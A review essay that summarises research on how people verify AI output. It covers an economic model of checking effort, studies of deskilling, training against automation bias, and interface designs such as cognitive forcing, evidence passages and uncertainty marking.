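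(1 − d) × h + d × [a + (1 − a) × φ(s) × h]

Here h is how often the worker is right on her own, a is how often the AI is right, and φ(s) is her detection rate when she spends effort s.

Checking brings diminishing returns. One formula the researchers use for the detection rate is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent checking and α is the worker's checking ability. If α is 1, the first half-unit of effort catches 39% of the errors and the second catches only another 24%. Further checks also take longer, because people do the easy ones first and leave the slow ones, such as repeating a calculation or consulting a specialist, until last. The worker stops when a little more checking is no longer worth the time it takes. If even the first bit isn't worth the time, she doesn't check at all.

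Each task she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount, so if delegating one task benefits her, delegating all of them benefits her most. She therefore does everything herself, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything without checking.

The researchers' illustrative numbers show how this can harm an employer. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A correct result is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while a wrong one loses them 6 and 12 respectively. Doing a task herself takes a worker of medium speed 2.5 in effort, and the employer bears the equivalent of 30% of her effort. For simplicity, assume that a check is all or nothing and lowers her payoff by 1.

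| What the worker does | Tasks right | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75.0% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 65.0% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks, catching 40% of errors | 75.5% | 3.22 | 7.23 |
| Delegates and checks, catching 35% of errors | 74.2% | 3.08 | 6.90 |

A worker who would catch 40% of the errors gains 0.12 by checking, so she checks. A worker who would catch 35% would lose 0.02, so she doesn't. Despite this small difference in ability, the first gets 75.5% of her tasks right and the second 65%. The employer would gain 2.00 if the second worker checked. She skips the check because she bears all the effort and has less at stake in the result than the employer, not because she is biased or mistaken about the AI.

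In this example, a small difference in ability creates a large difference in habit, and the habit accounts for most of the difference in results. The weaker checker would have got 74.2% of her tasks right if she had checked. She would have checked if doing so had taken 3% less effort.

The switch is abrupt here because the check is all or nothing. In the researchers' own version, workers can choose any amount of checking effort, and it falls gradually to zero as checking ability falls. The abrupt changes in that version come when people stop doing the work themselves. A faster worker, for whom doing a task costs only 1.1, does everything herself until her checking ability passes a certain point, then delegates everything and catches about 30% of the AI's errors. The slight improvement in checking that takes her past that point leaves her no worse off, but it lowers the employer's payoff by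 about 0.45 because more tasks end up wrong. A better AI can have a similar effect by leading fast workers who are poor checkers to delegate.

Huang and colleagues don't test their model's predictions, but they show how to estimate its quantities from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when working with the AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. Under the model, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That figure assumes the clinician started from the AI's answer, but they may have read the X-ray first, as usual. A proper test of the model would measure how well people check, then let them decide whether to check and see whether the weaker checkers stop where the model predicts.

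### Experience with AI and knowledge of the subject

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming training. All three groups tended to agree that AI-written code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look right and still behave incorrectly.

The groups handled these flaws differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were in the group without training. That group was also the most likely to say they sometimes gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

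Fawzy and colleagues also asked people how long they had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how many hours a week they programmed without AI. Only the hours spent programming without AI predicted how often people checked. Each step up the scale for those hours raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 31%. Hours of vibe coding made almost no difference. People who had been vibe coding longer were, however, less likely to respond to an error by prompting the AI again instead of debugging.

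These results fit Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that experience with AI agents didn't help people resolve silent defects. But the survey measured how often people said they checked, not what they caught. Mistakes may also have mattered more to the professionals, since 69% of them used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of people without training. The analysis didn't adjust for this, so higher stakes could explain some of the apparent effect of programming practice.

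People can know a subject without knowing how to program. The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study couldn't review code, but she could try out a page or a payroll process and judge whether it did what she wanted. Her checks failed most clearly on things she couldn't see directly, such as the backups. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly flagged long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

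The researchers found that her habits had still produced a platform whose checks covered 69 of 84 items from security standards and US health-privacy rules. Some of that coverage may have come from the AI agents that helped build the platform, because they may have learned those public standards in training. Persistent checking can therefore make up for some missing knowledge, especially with help, but people can't easily ask for a check on a problem they don't know exists.

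### What people learn when an AI does the work

If good checking depends on knowledge, relying on AI could make people worse at checking by keeping them from learning the subject. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. All of them had used Python weekly for at least a year, but none knew Trio. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant for two coding tasks, then gave everyone a quiz.

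The engineers with AI averaged 50% and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to catching an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

How the engineers used the AI seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use it, though, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The experiment also covered a single library and didn't follow people into later work. It shows that people learned less with AI, but it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had.

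Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied how well people understand programs they have just built with AI in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to make a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe, and randomly assigned each student one of two assistants. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so the student had to write or adapt the code. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code without being able to look through it.

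| Question | Right with the agent | Right with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first question, so the agent's users could barely recognise their own programs. But someone can forget how code looks and still be able to find a fault in it. Predicting the effect of a change is probably closer to what a reviewer does, and the two groups did equally well on that, though Balepur and colleagues suggest those questions may have been too easy.

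The students then added features to their websites, this time with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others. The researchers estimate that starting with more complete code raised the agent group's scores by about 18 percentage points, but understanding that code less well lowered them by about 20.

The study also shows how hard it is to separate habit from knowledge. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically by typing another prompt. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on a web-programming quiz at the start (71% against 60%). Careful review was still associated with better understanding after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but only seven students had reviewed file by file and six had let changes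 through automatically.

Knowledge of web programming predicted understanding among both chatbot users and agent users, but it predicted the quality of the website only among chatbot users. A teacher or manager looking only at the finished websites couldn't have told which agent users knew enough to check the agent's work.

Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on what the AI replaces. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Some of them may have asked because they already found the puzzles hard.

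*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in people's practice records were associated with slower improvement, except among users who appeared on the rosters of elite programming contests. Those users may have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Or perhaps only people who kept learning reached those contests.

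None of this shows that AI is making whole professions less knowledgeable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges that AI help often improves people's immediate work but not what they can later do alone, yet it doesn't treat this as proof that learning is declining at scale. The results vary with how the help is designed, and records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones.

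### Losing a skill already learned

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors' unaided performance after four Polish centres introduced such a system.

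The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. A doctor who finds fewer growths unaided would presumably also notice fewer of those the AI misses, although the study didn't measure that.

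The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. The patients or working conditions may have changed, but weaker skills could also have lowered that figure.

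Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. If so, they lost the habit of searching actively but kept the knowledge behind it, and their detection rate might recover after they work without AI for a while.

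## Can people be taught to verify better?

If working with AI can weaken people's habit of checking for themselves, as it may have done for the colonoscopy doctors, training might strengthen it. Researchers have tried warning people that an AI makes mistakes, telling them where it fails, letting them practise with feedback, and teaching them a procedure. Useful training helps people catch a larger share of mistakes without simply making them suspicious of everything. The improvement also has to carry over to tasks they didn't practise and last after the training ends.

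### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o.

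The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but serious, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

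| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. They also understate the harm, because the averages include three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in reasoning scores on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Some doctors may also never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

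Twenty hours of training didn't stop wrong advice from misleading doctors, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The course halved the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall instead of 14, and made no difference if they would also have lost 14. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give half of each group the flawed advice.

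A follow-up trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, began in January 2026 with a planned 50 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. It tests a nudge rather than more teaching. Doctors see information about the AI's baseline accuracy, along with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

### Telling people that the AI can be wrong

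Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings, the easiest form of teaching to give, had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims still influenced them just as much.

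*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports more success, at least at first. Participants played clinicians and classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always those with one particular mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table gives their approximate error rates on the mix that the AI got wrong.

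| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors once it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
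| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read nothing about accuracy, though the difference was reliable only for the later samples in the AI phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate is better than stating the success rate, but the difference between the group that read the error rate and the group that read the success rate could be due to chance.

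The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, which used the same warning and task, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants still made about eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people working without the AI.

The results after the AI was switched off are also less clear than they look. In the third experiment, people who hadn't read the warning did reliably worse than people who had never used the AI, while those who had read it did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from absorbing the AI's bias. But warned and unwarned people did not differ reliably from each other (15% against 24%). The unassisted phase also followed immediately, so the experiment didn't test whether any effect lasted until the next day.

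The researchers included a small test of transfer using samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the first two experiments, warned participants were about as likely as the others to extend the AI's mistake to these new samples.

Where the warnings worked, they don't seem to have made people reject good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on the samples the AI labelled correctly. But these participants could settle any doubt by looking at the picture, and people working alone rarely made mistakes. On harder tasks, a warning may create doubts that people can't resolve.

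In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some of their 131 participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of AI advice. One task was to sort geometric shapes by rules that participants had to work out, and the other was to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Participants told to be sceptical performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

A longer explanation can have the same problem. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high-school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a fuller text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. Students given the fuller text spent about four minutes on it. Both groups then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, four of them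 wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

| | Brief introduction | Fuller text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Criterion, c | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The increase in detections could be due to chance, but the increase in false alarms was statistically reliable. The study was small, but the text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better judges. Students who read it still felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

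Students who rejected a wrong solution usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong solutions and then solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Knowing that ChatGPT might be wrong does little to help someone who can't solve the puzzle themselves.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. One text warned that an AI's performance drops on inputs unlike its training data, which at least tells people when to be careful.

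### Teaching people where an AI fails

More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, people detected more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three domains.

The results with language models are less encouraging. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that looks for groups of questions an AI often gets wrong, describes what they have in common and turns the descriptions into guidelines, such as not using the AI for linear equations in one variable. People then learn the guidelines and answer practice questions. The training improved people's accuracy when they worked with an image-recognition system, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

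Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They proposed two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = AI errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the AI's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

A pattern counted if the AI got at least one in three of the matching questions wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

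Coverage limits how many errors this knowledge can help someone catch. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a user has learned one pattern with 11% coverage and an error ratio of 0.5. The pattern fits 11 wrong answers and 22 right ones. If she rejects all 33, her detection rate is 11% and she raises 22 false alarms. If she checks the 33 carefully instead, she can catch the same 11 errors and keep the 22 right answers. Either way, she will miss the other 89 errors unless something else prompts her to check them.

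Finding the patterns is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues knew which kinds of problem gave the AIs trouble because people had already labelled the problems by topic. They also tested automatic methods for finding the same patterns, with mixed results, and Mozannar and colleagues' method was far from accurate. A course based on inaccurate patterns would teach people to check the wrong things. Even accurate patterns can go out of date. The list for GPT-3.5, for example, would have been a poor guide to GPT-4o.

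Stringham and colleagues also ran a user study, in which teaching people the failure patterns helped them predict when the AI would be wrong. The study didn't show the same benefit for how accurately people answered with the AI's help. That could be because they learned to recognise risky questions but couldn't answer them themselves. At work, they could still benefit by passing those questions to a colleague, an option that an accuracy score doesn't account for.

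Users may also need simpler information about what an AI does well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for AI models, means little to most people. It proposes plain summaries of how a system is likely to perform and teaching that corrects common misconceptions, such as the belief that an AI's explanation reliably reflects how it reached its answer.

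### Practice on the AI's mistakes

People might learn more from missing an error and then finding out than from reading about errors. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study at Delft University of Technology, tested this with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and could change their own. The AI was right 80% of the time.

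After ten reviews, 177 participants did a debugging exercise. They examined the AI's answers on eight more reviews, judged whether each answer was right and corrected the highlighting. After each review, they learned whether the AI had been right and which corrections they had missed. The other 57 participants judged eight reviews without feedback. Everyone then did ten more reviews.

| People who did the exercise | Before | After |
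|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The exercise didn't make people better at resisting wrong advice, and they seem to have used less of the right advice. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy didn't improve either. The fall in accuracy was statistically reliable, but tiredness might explain some of it, since people spent an average of 51 minutes on the study.

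The exercise may have taught participants the wrong lesson, because they already underrated the AI. They estimated that it had been right on about six of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight, so they needed to learn to trust it more. He and colleagues deliberately showed them an AI that was wrong half the time, to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how accurate the AI really was. Reliance dropped most clearly in the group that saw the AI's failures first, although the order of the examples made no reliable difference.

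Earlier research on industrial automation was more promising. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid fail during training. Those people later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it, though still not all of it. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

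Those operators had readings they could compare with the aid's diagnosis. The programmers who found more silent defects after seeing their first results could run the code on new inputs. Someone reading a hotel review has general guidelines about how fake reviews tend to sound but can't find out whether the writer stayed at the hotel. Feedback on missed errors may help mainly when people can respond with a better check.

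### Teaching a procedure

Simply ordering people to verify achieves little, as Skitka found with students in a flight simulator, but a course can teach them how to do it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged about 13 to 15 discussed common faults in AI answers, then practised a routine in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and, if necessary, revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

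Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The workshop hadn't covered these problems, so they tested whether students could apply the training to new material, though the activity was fairly similar to the workshop's. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the AI needed.

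| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Students from the workshop were much more likely to question a poor answer. Their judgements of whether the AI's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should have. They weren't reliably better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (their average d′ was 0.53, against 0.28), but they seem to have handled their doubts better. When students without the workshop unnecessarily replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower than when they kept it. Students from the workshop showed no such drop.

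The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Clerc and colleagues also had to exclude 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those students were less motivated than the rest, excluding them would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The workshop also didn't teach students to check facts in outside sources.

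Students can also learn fact-checkers' methods. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high-school teachers to teach these methods in six 50-minute lessons in a government course. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging online material than 228 students in matched classes. Breakstone and colleagues (2021) found that students in an online college nutrition course also read laterally more often after similar instruction, but the study compared the same students before and after and had no separate comparison group.

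In both studies, the students judged websites and other online material, not AI answers. A reader can look up who owns a website, but a chatbot's answer may combine a dozen claims without naming any sources, so the reader first has to decide which claims to search for. The before-and-after comparisons also don't show whether students still read laterally months later, when no teacher was asking them to.

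### What a short course could contain

A short course based on this evidence would use tasks from the participants' own field, where they know enough to recognise an error. It would spend little time on how language models work or on general reminders that the models make mistakes. For lawyers, the examples might include a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, a quotation with altered wording and a brief that omits the most important precedent.

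The teacher would explain where the participants' current AI tool tends to fail and where it is reliable, then show how to check for each common failure, such as by reading the cited passage or running the code on an input likely to expose a mistake. Participants would write down why they accepted or rejected each output, because Tao and colleagues found in a randomised experiment that this reduced overreliance without increasing false alarms.

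Participants would practice by checking a mix of right and wrong outputs, then seeing which errors they had missed and which right answers they had rejected. If the tool they use is mostly right, most of the practice outputs should be right too, or the exercise may teach excessive distrust, as the one at Delft did. The feedback should also identify the check that would have revealed each missed error.

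These parts come from separate studies with different tasks and participants, so an employer would still have to test the course as a whole. If there isn't room for everyone at once, the employer could randomly choose who takes it first and use the others as an untrained comparison group, which Qazi and colleagues lacked. Several weeks later, both groups could check an unfamiliar kind of document containing a few planted errors, while researchers recorded which sources they opened, which errors they caught and which correct statements they rejected.

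## Can tools make people check where it counts?

People who learn how to check AI answers in a course still have to remember to do it on a busy day months later. Software can prompt them every time, because it controls what they see and when. It can hide the AI's answer until the person has thought about the question, show evidence beside the answer, mark the doubtful parts, or interrupt before a risky step. All of these take time or attention. A good design gets people to spend that effort on wrong answers without leading them to reject right ones.

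### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they see or accept the AI's answer. TiCoder does this by asking programmers about tests before showing them any code. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three simpler designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

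In one forcing design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table gives the share of choices in which people picked the right ingredient to replace.

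| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is an estimate calculated from the other two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people also seem to have used the AI's correct suggestions slightly less, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. On the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ reliably, so we can't tell from this experiment which is best.

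People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort do better at the whole task when the AI was wrong, including choosing the replacement. People who enjoy it less got better at finding the ingredient but not reliably better at the whole task.

Later tests had mixed results. In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues studied partial explanations, which show some of the AI's reasoning and leave the person to work out the rest. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. That might be because a complete solution lets people check every step. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations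 introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Forcing may even make automation bias worse. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites as evidence work by Ashktorab and colleagues, who had people read first, highlight text or come up with their own answer while working with an assistant that made some things up.

Which question a tool makes people answer also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. The remaining groups answered both questions or neither.

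The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking both questions may not have helped and may even have done harm. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so users' opinions were again a poor guide to which design worked.

Reducing overreliance is also easier than helping people choose when to rely on an AI. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw the AI's uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each design reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but the designs generally didn't help people separate good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't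 have, or after ignoring it when it was right. Requiring students to write reasons, as Tao and colleagues did, worked better, perhaps because a reason has to address the particular suggestion.

### Passages or explanations

A tool can also make checking easier by showing the evidence for an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They used an AI to extract facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. They then replaced some of the answers with plausible false ones. For example, an article about camera traps might come with an answer about drones carrying thermal cameras. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

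The 162 participants, all members of the public, judged 15 answers each. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw an AI-written explanation. The detection and false-alarm rates below are estimates based on the group averages:

detection rate = ½ + (share judged correctly − share accepted) ÷ (2 × share of answers that are wrong)

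| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, so the passages saved more than a quarter of the time with little or no loss of accuracy. The explanations saved even more time, but people who read them caught only about half as many errors. Their overall accuracy stayed similar because they rejected almost no right answers. By these estimates, the explanations barely changed how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They mainly made people more willing to accept an answer, while the passages made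 people more willing to reject one. All three groups were about equally confident.

The explanations may have been unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. Even so, it sometimes argued that a wrong answer was wrong. A tool that gave arguments for and against each answer might do better.

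Passages have limits too, since three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to judge a summary. When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation and somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which people had hardly opened the supporting material, so the results apply to people who look at the evidence, and many users may not.

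In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the AI supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations can help if they make checking easy enough. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, including tasks in which a simulated AI suggested a way through a maze. Overreliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money people could earn by being right. People have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much effort as solving the original problem.

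### What makes a justification easy to check

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called error verifiability, which is how well an AI's justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. A bad justification makes both right and wrong answers look right.

To calculate it, a rater judges answers with and without the justification. The researchers sort the answers by whether the AI was right and by whether the rater judged them correctly without the justification. This gives four groups, and the score is the rater's average accuracy across them once the justification is available:

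error verifiability = ¼ × (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4)

A rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, however accurate the AI is, because they are right about every answer in the two groups of correct answers and wrong about every answer in the other two.

Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models didn't produce justifications that were easier to check. On all five sets of maths and factual questions, the most accurate of the seven models tended to score among the lowest for how easy their justifications were to check. The researchers also tested a small model, Tulu 3.1, at different stages of its training. They looked at its wrong answers to school maths problems that had fooled raters when shown without a justification. Raters who saw the justification caught 72% of these answers from before the model was trained on people's preferences, and 60% from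 after. Such training may make faulty reasoning read more smoothly and remove clues that something is wrong.

Two methods that added new information helped, raising scores by roughly 0.02 to 0.09. For maths, a tool compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger AI checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the AI sound less certain when its measured confidence was low.

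Most of the raters were AI models, so these gains may not carry over to people. In the one test with people, 19 students judged 84% of maths answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one. That test was too small to show that the justifications did harm, but they weren't much help to students who could already check the maths themselves.

### Marking what the AI is unsure about

If only one of ten claims in an AI's answer is doubtful, marking that claim should save people from checking the other nine. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this idea in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could click the AI's links or search the web before deciding.

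The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions. One had no marks, and another gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third displayed the answer as a diagram of arguments for and against its main claim, with a score for each. The last shaded individual words red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final answers right |
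|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 45% | 23% | 62% |
| Each argument | 48% | 18% | 65% |
| Individual words | 43% | 11% | 65% |

None of the marks reliably improved people's final decisions. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall, in 73% of cases compared with 67% without marks. Scores for the whole answer or for each argument made people less confident in their final answers.

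The scores for each argument changed where people checked. People who saw these scores searched the web for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. In the whole-answer group, people reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. In the groups with word marks or no marks, search rates did not differ reliably between wrong and right answers.

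But people who saw the scores for each argument checked less overall. They ran searches on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without marks, and clicked links on 32%, compared with 56%. Since they still searched about a third of the time when the AI was wrong, the scores seem to have mainly reduced searches on right answers. That would be useful if the scores were reliable enough. Some participants noticed that they weren't, and one said the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers".

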